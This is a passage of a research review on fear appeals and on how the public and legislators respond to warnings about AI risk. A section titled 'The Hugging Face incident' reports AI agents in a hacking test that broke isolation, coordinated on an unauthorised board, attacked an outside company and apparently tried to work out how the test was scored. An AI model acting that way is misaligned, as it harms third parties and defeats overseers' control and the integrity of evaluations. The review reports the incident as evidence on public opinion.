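Tannenbaum and colleagues tested two versions of the claim that fear appeals need to include efficacy. The data supported the weaker version, that a message works less well if it doesn't assure people that they can take the recommended action or that the action will help. They did not support the stronger version, that such a message backfires. Practical advice often doesn't distinguish between the two. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide to Witte's theory, warns that health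 messages that don't explain how to reduce a risk "can backfire".

The meta-analysis also compared very frightening messages with moderately frightening ones, using 21 samples from experiments with several levels of fear. The difference was −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24. This provides no evidence that making a strong warning even scarier helps, although the interval leaves room for a modest gain or loss. Exaggerating a threat to frighten people more may therefore not persuade them more. But a message can also be made more frightening without becoming less accurate, for example by adding a photograph of a diseased lung.

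Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. This finding describes averages across kinds of message, behaviour and audience, and some individual experiments did produce negative results. The results varied much more than chance would explain, so some conditions make a large difference, and the theories the researchers tested may not have captured all of them.

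Three of the experiments show how easy it would be to choose a study to suit an argument:

- Wong and Cappella (2009) found no effect from a frightening message with low efficacy (d = −0.01, 277 people) and a large effect from one with high efficacy (d = 0.81, 278 people).
- Smalec and Klingle (2000), who studied bulimia, found an apparent backfire with low efficacy (−0.60) and a very large benefit with high efficacy (1.40). But each figure came from only 22 people, so the backfire could easily be chance.
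- Wurtele and Maddux (1987), who studied exercise, found that a frightening message worked very well with no efficacy statement at all (1.42). It worked about as well with statements on both kinds of efficacy (1.22), and did nothing useful with a statement on self-efficacy alone (−0.11). Each figure came from 40 people.

### What happens when people feel powerless

Critics think that pooling so many different studies hides how often fear appeals fail. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021), they argue that these messages trigger defensive reactions and work only in rare cases.

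Peters, Ruiter and Kok used stricter criteria in *Threatening communication* (2013), including only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In the six studies that qualified, increasing either threat or efficacy changed behaviour only when the other was high (d = 0.31 for threat and 0.71 for efficacy).

The figure of 0.31 is close to the average Tannenbaum and colleagues found, so the two sides agree fairly well about audiences who think they can act. But for people who feel powerless, the larger meta-analysis suggests that frightening messages still help a little, while the smaller one suggests that they don't help at all.

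Part of the explanation may be that the larger analysis combined behaviour with attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change. Tannenbaum and colleagues reply that they also analysed the three separately and got consistent results. With only six studies, a small benefit for people who feel powerless could also have gone undetected.

Researchers seldom run experiments that measure behaviour, and more of them would help to settle whether frightening messages work or backfire. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies, by Sato and Takasaki, measured whether people got vaccinated. It found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccine. On balance, a frightening message that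 offers no effective action is probably more likely to have no effect than to do harm.

### Dire climate messages and belief in a just world

Feinberg and Willer, who also ran the early experiments on moral reframing, proposed a different reason a frightening message might fail. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), they argued that dire news about the climate threatens many people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable, and that these people protect the belief by denying or discounting global warming.

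The participants in their first experiment were 97 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, the students rated statements about how just the world is. They also read a news article about either the apocalyptic consequences of global warming or possible technological solutions. According to a summary in Josh Blackman's *From Freakanomics* (2011), the apocalyptic article made students with stronger just-world beliefs more sceptical about global warming. The article about solutions made students less sceptical, however just they thought the world was.

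The second experiment tried to change people's belief in a just world instead of only measuring it. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* reports that 45 people in 15 American cities unscrambled sentences. Half got sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the others got sentences denying this. The researchers then measured the participants' scepticism about climate change. Feinberg and Willer concluded that both experiments supported their explanation.

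These samples are small. With 22 or 23 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about d = 0.85 or larger, nearly three times the average effect of a fear appeal. The two articles also differed in content as well as tone, since only the upbeat one described solutions. Its readers may have become less sceptical because they learned that something could be done, as Witte's model would predict. Willer recommended both removing apocalyptic messages and adding solutions, but the first experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

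### One gloomy message and four outcomes

A much larger study, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), tested a similar kind of message. It recruited 59,440 people in 63 countries and sorted them by how strongly they already believed in climate change rather than by their belief in a just world. Each person received one of 11 short interventions or, in the control group, read a passage from a literary text. One intervention used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change to provoke negative emotions. In another, people wrote a letter for a child to read in the future.

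The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, participants could do up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page they completed.

The gloomy message increased sharing the most, by 12.1% compared with the control group. Even people who doubted climate change became more willing to share. None of the interventions reduced average belief or policy support. But the gloomy message appeared to reduce support for climate policies among people whose initial belief was below about 65 on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 85.7, so these people were a minority, but they are the ones a campaign most needs to persuade.

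People who received the gloomy message also planted fewer trees. It is less clear that the gloom caused this, because several other interventions, including the letter to a child, had the same effect. The interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have had less time left for the task. Some of the negative effects remained after the researchers adjusted for time. The researchers suggest that people who had just thought about the consequences of climate change may have felt that planting a few trees was pointless, but the experiment can't confirm this.

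A campaign that judged these messages by how often people shared them would have chosen the gloomy one and missed the loss of support among doubters. Expert judgment might not have helped much either. In a linked study, academics could not accurately predict how the interventions would affect tree planting among the American participants.

### An anti-drug campaign that may have backfired

The National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign offers some evidence of backlash outside experiments. The US government spent nearly $1 billion on it between 1998 and 2004, and Congress required an evaluation. *The Best Laid Plans* (Hornik and Jacobsohn, 2009) summarises the results, which Hornik and colleagues published in 2008.

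The evaluators interviewed a nationally representative sample of young people aged 9 to 18 in four rounds, starting with 8,117 and ending with 5,126. Most remembered seeing the advertisements, typically two or three a week. But marijuana use was no lower in 2004 than in 2000, and it did not vary with how many advertisements they had seen.

The evaluators also found signs of harm among young people who had not used marijuana. Of those who had seen fewer than four advertisements a month, 82.3% said in the next round that they definitely intended to avoid it, compared with 78.4% of those who had seen 12 or more. In one comparison between rounds, those who had seen more advertisements were also slightly more likely to start using marijuana.

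The evaluators did not randomly assign teenagers to see the advertisements, so something else may have caused the difference of about four percentage points. Teenagers who were already curious about marijuana, for example, might have noticed and remembered more advertisements about it. The evaluators adjusted for many background differences and for earlier attitudes, but they could not adjust for differences they hadn't measured.

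Other analyses of the federal antidrug media campaign were less clear. The US Government Accountability Office, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *No Significant Effects from Exposure to Federal Antidrug Media Campaign*, reported that exposure had no significant overall effect on starting to use marijuana. The unfavourable results came from one round of interviews and from certain subgroups, including girls. Scheier and colleagues (2011) reported that the campaign had positive effects.

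If the campaign did backfire, fear may not have been the reason. Some advertisements showed the harms of drugs, but others taught young people how to refuse them or showed the benefits of living without them. The campaign did not emphasize the harms of marijuana more heavily until late 2002. Hornik and Jacobsohn suggest that seeing so many advertisements may have made young people think drug use was common among their peers. A warning that nobody is doing anything about AI could similarly make inaction seem normal.

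### From sunscreen to AI policy

Sunscreen protects whoever uses it, but someone who spends time writing to a legislator about AI benefits only if enough other people write and the resulting law works. In Witte's terms, self-efficacy may be high, since most people can write a letter. Response efficacy is the weak point, because the reader has to believe both that letters can change the vote and that the law would make AI safer.

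Witte thought that people see some hazards, including nuclear reactor accidents and DNA technology, as both terrible and hard to understand. She expected these hazards to produce fear control, because people feel seriously threatened and don't know what to do. AI seems to fit this description. But she counted "angry protests" by people living near a reactor as fear control, alongside denial and avoidance, and a campaign for AI regulation might welcome such protests. Her model was designed mainly to explain how people respond to advice, so a message that fails under the model could still succeed politically.

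Some of the health findings may still apply to AI risk. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no clear difference between health messages and messages on other subjects. They also found that fear appeals work better when they ask for a single action than a repeated one. Signing a petition is a single action, but a long campaign needs people to keep acting. Few of the experiments asked people to do anything like influencing a government.

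Climate is a closer comparison, because an individual can do little about it alone and the main remedies are political. The 63-country study suggests that gloomy messages about AI could spread widely while putting some doubters off regulation. This prediction is tentative, because AI is not yet strongly polarizing and people who doubt AI's risks may be easier to persuade than climate sceptics. Experiments that compare fear and hope in messages about AI are a better guide than analogies with health or climate.

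If Witte's model is right, exaggerated warnings may also backfire by leaving people with nothing they can do, even if people believe them and they are never proved wrong. "AI will kill everyone within ten years" is one example. Quoting Marcus Williams's reported 70% forecast without its condition, that there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, has a similar problem because it removes the only part that shows what might help. No study discussed here has tested this with AI warnings, although it would be easy to show one group the forecast with the condition and another group the forecast without it.

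A campaign for the bill requiring 90 days of testing could follow its warning with, "The committee votes on Tuesday and two members are undecided. Here is how to call them." The caller would know what to do and have some reason to think it might matter. The campaign would have to be as careful here as in the warning, because claiming that one phone call will make AI safe would also be an exaggeration.

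## How does the public respond to warnings of AI catastrophe?

People who read that AI could cause a catastrophe tend to rate the danger somewhat higher afterwards, and they don't seem to worry less about the harms AI already causes. Warnings can also raise support for regulation, though they usually change beliefs more than they change this support. When people have to choose between warnings, they find those about jobs and children more compelling than those about extinction.

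### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics think extinction warnings do damage even when they persuade people. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in 2023 that such warnings distract from the harm AI is already doing, which benefits the companies that make it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) calls this the distraction hypothesis and tests it in three preregistered online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total.

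One group read five news items about existential threats from AI, a second read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and their opening lines, which ChatGPT rewrote in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ only in content. The first study had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

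The table compares readers of the existential headlines with the control group. "Capability" means the extent to which people thought AI could cause the harm, and "impact" means how much they thought the harm would matter if it happened.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | p | p after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <.01 | <.01 |
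| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | <.01 | .01 |
| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | .04 | .25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <.01 | <.01 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | .02 | .22 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | .27 | .56 |
| Immediate risks, impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | <.01 | .051 |
| Immediate risks, impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | .45 | .67 |
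| Immediate risks, likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | .03 | .37 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | .59 | .71 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. If all of them were false and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, three or four would still look significant. Several results that looked significant on their own no longer do once the p-values are corrected for this.

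The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. On the five-point scale, the increase was 6% or 7% of the scale's range, and it remained statistically significant after the correction both times. On the ten-point scale, the increase was only about 3% of the range and was not significant after the correction.

Only one result in the table supports the distraction hypothesis. In the second study, readers of the existential headlines thought the immediate harms would matter less (−0.42), though the difference narrowly missed significance after correction. But those readers also tended to think the same harms were more likely, and neither effect appeared in the larger third study. In the first study, contrary to the hypothesis, the headlines made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm. Participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than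 existential ones.

The experiments are evidence against the idea that people who start to worry about extinction stop worrying about bias, at least in the minutes after reading. The ratings can't settle the whole dispute, because a participant can rate both deepfakes and extinction nine out of ten, while a newspaper has one front page and a legislature has limited hours. Hanna and Bender's complaint is partly about who gets that space and time.

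### Fear and hope

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans that Johanna Roniger ran for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Three groups each read a different article explaining that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. A control group read none of these.

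The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Of its readers, 9% put the existential risk from AI at the top of a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who put it at the bottom was a third of the control group's.

All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI above the control group's level. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that hope wins more support for regulation than fear.

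Roniger's analysis suggests that the hopeful article did well because its readers were more inclined to think that regulation would work and found the article more credible. This fits Witte's claim that frightened people need to believe in the remedy. Being less frightening does not explain the article's success, since people who felt more fear supported regulation more. For a six-month pause in AI development, however, the fearful article had the strongest effect, perhaps because a pause requires less faith in a regulator.

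All three articles described the same basic danger, so the fearful article's lower credibility may not be a penalty for exaggeration. Readers may instead distrust an article that has only bad news. None of the experiments in this section compared an accurate warning with an exaggerated version of it, so they provide little evidence on whether overstating the risk would have helped or hurt.

Roniger also used only one article for each tone, so other differences between the articles could explain her results. She asks readers to treat them with caution because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

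### Beliefs change more than policy support

An experiment in May 2024 also found that a warning increased support for regulation, but it increased pessimism about AI's effects much more. In the experiment, 877 Americans read a mock news article about the dangers of AI for jobs, health care, public safety and education, while a control group read only a short definition of AI. On seven-point scales, those who read the article expected AI's effects to be 0.80 points worse than the control group did, but rated federal regulation only 0.21 points more important.

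A matching article about AI's benefits improved expectations by 0.40 points and did not significantly change support for regulation. The warning also reduced people's faith in science's ability to solve problems by 0.22 points. These figures may be slightly off because the survey dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so it may have kept more impatient respondents.

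Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar imbalance in an experiment with 2,142 Americans. A message about AI's energy use lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on the environment by 29.4 points, on a scale from −100 to 100, but raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points.

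The same message, which covered only energy and emissions, also lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity by 10.5 points. A warning about one kind of harm can apparently make people more pessimistic about AI in general, as the extinction headlines may have done in Hoes and Gilardi's first study. The message about environmental benefits had no such effect on views about humanity.

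One explanation for the small changes in policy support is that support was already high. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025 and found strong support for regulating AI in all seven countries. When asked to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations, respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first.

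Support still had room to rise, averaging about 42 on a scale up to 100 in the control group of the environmental experiment. Political views may also limit support. Roniger found that Republicans in her sample saw more risk from AI but were less supportive of regulating it. Lundgren and Tallberg, who asked only whether AI "requires regulation", found no link between support and left–right ideology. Such a general question may miss disagreements that appear when people are asked about a federal agency.

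A one-sentence warning may have almost no effect on public support for developing AI. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested single sentences in a national survey before ChatGPT existed. Among people who read that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity, 55% supported developing it, compared with 58% of those who did not read this warning.

### High concern, low priority

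GovAI's *Appendix C* (2019) reports a survey in which Americans rated harm from AI and harm from synthetic biology as tied for the least likely of 15 global risks. On average, respondents put the chance of harm from AI at 45%.

AI was much more prominent by June 2025, but still not a priority. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports a Seismic Foundation poll of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet in this and other polls, around 60% of people said they were concerned that humans could lose control of AI.

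The worries people name most often are about everyday life. In the five-country poll, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about AI's effect on relationships. In an Anthropic survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, 64% named job loss as a fear and 71% supported government involvement in overseeing AI, according to a second-hand report by Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site.

A national survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that Americans see both risks and benefits in AI and that the issue is not polarised, although the parties differ in how much they trust scientists to protect the public interest. All these surveys predate the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, and opinion may have changed since.

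### Making people choose between warnings

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which warnings would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. They used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), in which respondents see four messages at a time and pick the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times, so they saw each message three or four times on average.

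People often rate every message highly when they can. Forcing them to choose between messages prevents this and shows by how much one message beats another. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, which were also the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly among Trump voters. Inequality and mental health scored lower, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, but ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

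When a theme has only three messages, one weak message can pull down the theme's score. A message about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt reality did so badly that the mental health theme would have scored around zero without it.

MaxDiff also can't show whether a message works, because it has no control group. Suppose four groups each read a different message, a fifth reads none, and all five rate their concern about AI from 1 to 10. Another sample then sees all four messages together 100 times. A message's simplest MaxDiff score is the number of times people pick it as the most compelling minus the number of times they pick it as the least compelling.

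| Message | Average concern | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | MaxDiff score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | – | – | – |
| Jobs | 6.2 | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Children | 6.0 | 35 | 12 | +23 |
| Weapons | 5.7 | 15 | 28 | −13 |
| Extinction | 5.5 | 10 | 50 | −40 |

The extinction message raises concern by half a point but ranks last of the four messages by a wide margin. The ranking scores always add up to zero, so they show only how the messages compare with each other. A message can score below zero even if it works, and the top-ranked message can still put people off.

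The October test is therefore useful to a campaign choosing the message for a single advertisement. It does not support the paper's broader statement that existential risk messages are ineffective with the public. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by Roniger had control groups, and people who read about existential risk rated that risk higher than people who didn't. Those results are compatible with existential risk messages ranking last in MaxDiff, which compares messages with each other and not with a control group.

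Respondents were also predicting what would move them, which people aren't always good at. Trippenbach and colleagues also caution that people in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The researchers have an interest in the result. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, one works for the campaign agency Blue State, and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Their paper recommends building campaigns on everyday harms, and the message test supports that recommendation. They still think extinction is a real danger, and that public anger about jobs and children could produce laws on testing, audits and liability that would also reduce the risk of extinction.

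The argument is weakest on whether this would happen, as Trippenbach and colleagues largely admit. They say a campaign about everyday harms could lead only to measures such as age limits for chatbots. Even a compelling warning about job losses may make voters want retraining or a tax on automation, and see little point in the bill requiring 90 days of safety tests.

### Why some people reject the extinction warning

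Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages do badly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence of these effects for AI. The first reason is hard to reconcile with the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by Roniger, since people defending themselves against thoughts of death would presumably have dismissed the risk instead of rating it higher.

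Another way to find out is to ask people. After the Center for AI Safety published its statement in 2023, a survey of 1,101 Americans asked whether they agreed with it and why. The 342 who disagreed gave these reasons most often, and some gave more than one:

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
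| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

The most common objection is that other problems matter more, which fits AI's low ranking in the polls. The objection may also be partly a reaction to the wording, since the statement invites people to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who thinks nuclear war is the greater danger can reject the statement and still want AI companies to test their models. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other problems mattered more (43% against 28%), and many of them had climate change in mind.

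Hardly anyone dismissed the risk as science fiction, though campaigners often worry that people will. But people's stated reasons can be rationalisations. Someone who thinks the idea sounds like a film might write "not yet" because it seems a more serious answer.

Some of these objections rest on factual beliefs that an explanation could change, such as the belief that a program can do only what its makers intended. The audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 heard a long explanation. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens extinction. A moderator then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

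The median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates how persuasive the event was. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could move only in large jumps. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both questionnaires, 54 chose the same range twice, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

Attendees also became more confident in their answers, especially those who had heard little about the subject before. This may be because they understood the arguments better, or because listening to a fluent speaker for an hour made a difficult question seem simpler. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, acknowledges that attendees may have felt some pressure to report higher estimates after the talk. They answered the second questionnaire at the event, so the results can't show whether their new views lasted.

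### The Hugging Face incident

A real event may do more than an argument to make catastrophe seem plausible. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

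METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in the same month. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main motive was to find out how the test's scoring worked.

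Engagious was testing messages about AI risk at the time. It ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial to show their response as they listened.

The July script argued that people should take catastrophic risk seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that warnings of future dangers no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering to them.

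The comparison is only suggestive, because people were not randomly assigned to the two scripts and the groups met weeks apart while the news was changing. The August script also acknowledged that the danger sounds like Hollywood science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive. It replaced the claim that AI is making people dumber, which had been poorly received because users didn't think it applied to them, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Engagious calls the effect of the Hugging Face account "sizable" but gives no figure, and the other changes could explain part of it.

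A simple randomised test could give one group the executives' warnings and another the incident, with every other sentence the same. Until someone runs one, the best reason to believe Engagious is that its account fits what Trippenbach and colleagues say about experience. They attribute the influence of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, partly to its viewers' knowledge of Hiroshima. Before July 2026, a speaker describing AI agents that escape a test and attack someone had few real cases to cite.

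The executives may instead have failed because conservatives did not trust them. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, one American in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. Trusted sources included university researchers and independent technology journalists. Brodeur and colleagues found that it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered their environmental message, but neither messenger had the executives' commercial interest in AI.

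Participants in the July groups backed six specific measures, including federal testing of AI systems and mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. Conservatives disliked the idea of "more regulation" but were more receptive to particular rules. A campaign for the 90-day testing bill might therefore win their support without convincing them that AI could kill everyone.

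Participants also heard an opposing script about how AI would greatly improve health, food production and the economy. Many did not believe it, so audiences can be as sceptical of exaggerated benefits as they are of exaggerated dangers.

A truthful description of the Hugging Face incident can still leave an exaggerated impression. The incident is evidence that AI agents can cooperate to attack a company without being told to, but not that they want to harm people or could kill everyone. The August participants responded by bringing up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Engagious also presented its script to them before METR and OpenAI published their detailed reports on 26 August, so they judged the incident without knowing METR's finding that the agents were mainly trying to understand how a test was scored.

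## How do legislators respond to stories, moral appeals and warnings about AI?

Stories and ethical arguments about AI seem to get legislators' attention about as well as expert information and economic arguments do. There is much less evidence that they change what legislators support. In an experiment on childcare policy, a story made state legislators less willing to promote the policy, although the same story had increased support among the public. No published experiment appears to have tested how legislators respond to accurate or exaggerated warnings of AI catastrophe. The best evidence on those warnings comes from committee reports, votes and a veto message.

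### Emails to every state legislature

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. The emails invited legislators to a webinar on AI policy, and each office received one of six versions at random.

Each email contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as the control, only some background on the think tank. It also stressed either the ethical implications of AI or economic and technological competition. In their summary of the study, Schiff and Schiff describe one story about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software, and another about growing rivalry between the United States and China.

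The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Engagement was 34% higher with a story than in the control group, and 28% higher with expert information. Stories and expert information were about equally effective. The ethical and economic frames were also about equally effective, in both parties.

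The increases of 34% and 28% are relative, so their practical size depends on how many offices in the control group engaged. If 3% did, a story would lead about one more office in every hundred to engage, and if 30% did, about ten more. Some of the increase may also come from what the emails offered, because the control email linked to the think tank's website, which is probably less tempting than a story about a wrongful arrest.

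The result for the ethical frame is encouraging for people who want to make moral arguments about AI, because one might expect legislators to care more about jobs and China. But every email used one of the two frames, so the experiment can't show whether either worked better than no frame. The ethical emails also dealt with harms like the arrest of Robert Williams, and a legislator who wants to read about him may find a warning of extinction either more urgent or far-fetched.

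### Why clicks in 2021 may not predict votes now

Clicking on a link takes a second and commits a legislator to nothing, and some might click to prepare a case against regulation. A legislator who attends the webinar and agrees with it still has to find a bill to support, get it through a committee and perhaps vote against the party. Schiff and Schiff were studying how issues get onto the agenda, and clicks are a reasonable measure of that, but they are weak evidence about the later stages.

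The emails also went out about a year before ChatGPT's release. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected officials in counties, cities and townships in 2022 and again in 2023. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%. The share who expected AI's overall effects up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

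Something other than ChatGPT may have contributed to these changes, and the findings about local officials may not apply to state legislators. But state legislatures changed too, considering 191 AI bills in 2023, which Hatz and colleagues describe as a 440% increase on the year before. An email about AI was probably unusual in 2021, and it now competes with many others. Schiff and Schiff found that offices engaged more in states with less experience of AI policy, so the same emails might get less engagement today. However, 52% of the local officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so many would presumably still welcome help.

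### A childcare story that backfired

Advocates often advise each other to tell legislators stories. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (*When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, 2021) tested this advice in late 2019. They invited 7,387 state and territorial legislators to take a survey and analysed 623 responses.

One group read about Alisha and Jason, a couple in Denver who could not find affordable care for their two small children. The story explained how state subsidies and incentives for childcare providers would help families like theirs. A second group read the same arguments without the couple, a third read the arguments followed by a shorter version of the story, and a control group read nothing. The legislators then answered questions on seven-point scales. The researchers measured intention to advocate by asking how likely the legislators were to discuss the policies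 with colleagues, introduce them for debate or ask an aide for a briefing.

The table compares legislators who read the full story with the control group.

| Measure | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the policies | −0.27 | .210 |
| Intention to advocate | −0.36 | .044 |
| Agreement with arguments for the policies | −0.30 | .063 |
| Agreement with arguments against them | +0.42 | .022 |

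All four differences were unfavorable to the story. The drop in intention to advocate was small, about 0.23 standard deviations, and neither of the two significant results would remain significant after a strict correction for four tests. The study is therefore better evidence that the story failed to help than that it did harm. The plain arguments did not change support for the policies either.

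The story's largest negative effect was on Republicans' agreement with the arguments for the policies. But party mattered far more than any message. Republicans' support for the policies was almost three points lower than Democrats'.

The researchers had expected the story to work because it had worked on the public that same autumn, including on people who were least inclined to support the policies. They suggest several reasons why legislators might differ:

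- Liberal legislators already supported the policies strongly (6.36 out of 7 among fiscal liberals), so they had little room to move up.
- Most legislatures had recently debated childcare, so many legislators had a record to defend.
- The story appealed to equity, which may put off conservatives in a highly partisan setting.
- Legislators have to weigh budgets and deals with colleagues, and they tell stories like this one themselves, so they may be more sceptical of them.

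Winett and colleagues could not test these explanations against each other, and they accept that stories may not work on legislators for this issue.

The two studies' results are compatible because the AI email study measured attention and the childcare study measured support. A legislator may open a story out of curiosity and dislike its conclusion. AI was also a newer subject than childcare in 2021. If familiarity with a subject makes legislators resist stories about it, AI stories will work less well as legislatures gain experience with AI.

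Because legislators differ from the public, a script that does well in message tests with voters, like those Engagious tested, could still fail in a legislator's office. Winett and colleagues suggest that when legislators are entrenched, advocates might do better to persuade their constituents. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) offers some support for this. It reports that state legislators follow both local constituents and national politicians when they choose priorities, and that politically engaged partisans in their own states influence them more than other constituents do.

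Some groups try to show legislators a danger instead of describing it. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* reports that the nonprofit CivAI has given demonstrations to a multistate group of lawmakers and testified to a committee of the Texas House. Legislators might be less sceptical of a demonstration than of a story, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

### Policy research and economic evidence

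*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) tested whether briefings change legislators' support for bills. In one state legislature, an aide to the Veterans Caucus privately briefed legislators on nonpartisan technical research about bills that Zelizer had chosen at random. Legislators were 60% more likely to support the bills they were briefed on, mostly by cosponsoring them.

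Legislators who received a critical briefing on one bill, which had a drafting flaw, were less likely to cosponsor it or vote for it. This suggests they were responding to what the aide told them and not just to the attention.

The briefings persuaded legislators who were already inclined to support a bill but did not win over the others, so they increased polarisation. Their effects were largest when the aide and the legislator were similar. A campaign that emails legislators who don't know it about AI should expect smaller effects, because veterans' bills arouse less opposition than AI regulation and the aide worked inside the building for a group the legislators knew.

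Economic evidence is a natural choice for a campaign that prefers pragmatic arguments. For *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (2022), Purtle, Nelson and colleagues emailed 6,509 state legislators about child abuse and other childhood trauma. One group received figures for their own state and an estimate of what the problem cost that state's public services. A second group received only the state figures, and a third received only national figures.

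Legislators' offices opened 22.8% of the first emails with cost estimates, compared with 14.8% of those with only state figures and 18.5% of those with national figures. But the cost estimates did not change how often offices clicked on the policy brief or asked the researchers for advice. Purtle and colleagues could not tell whether a legislator or an aide had opened an email.

The differences in opening rates are also less certain than they look. The researchers assigned whole states to each group so that colleagues would not compare emails, which left only 50 units to randomise. When they allowed for this, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

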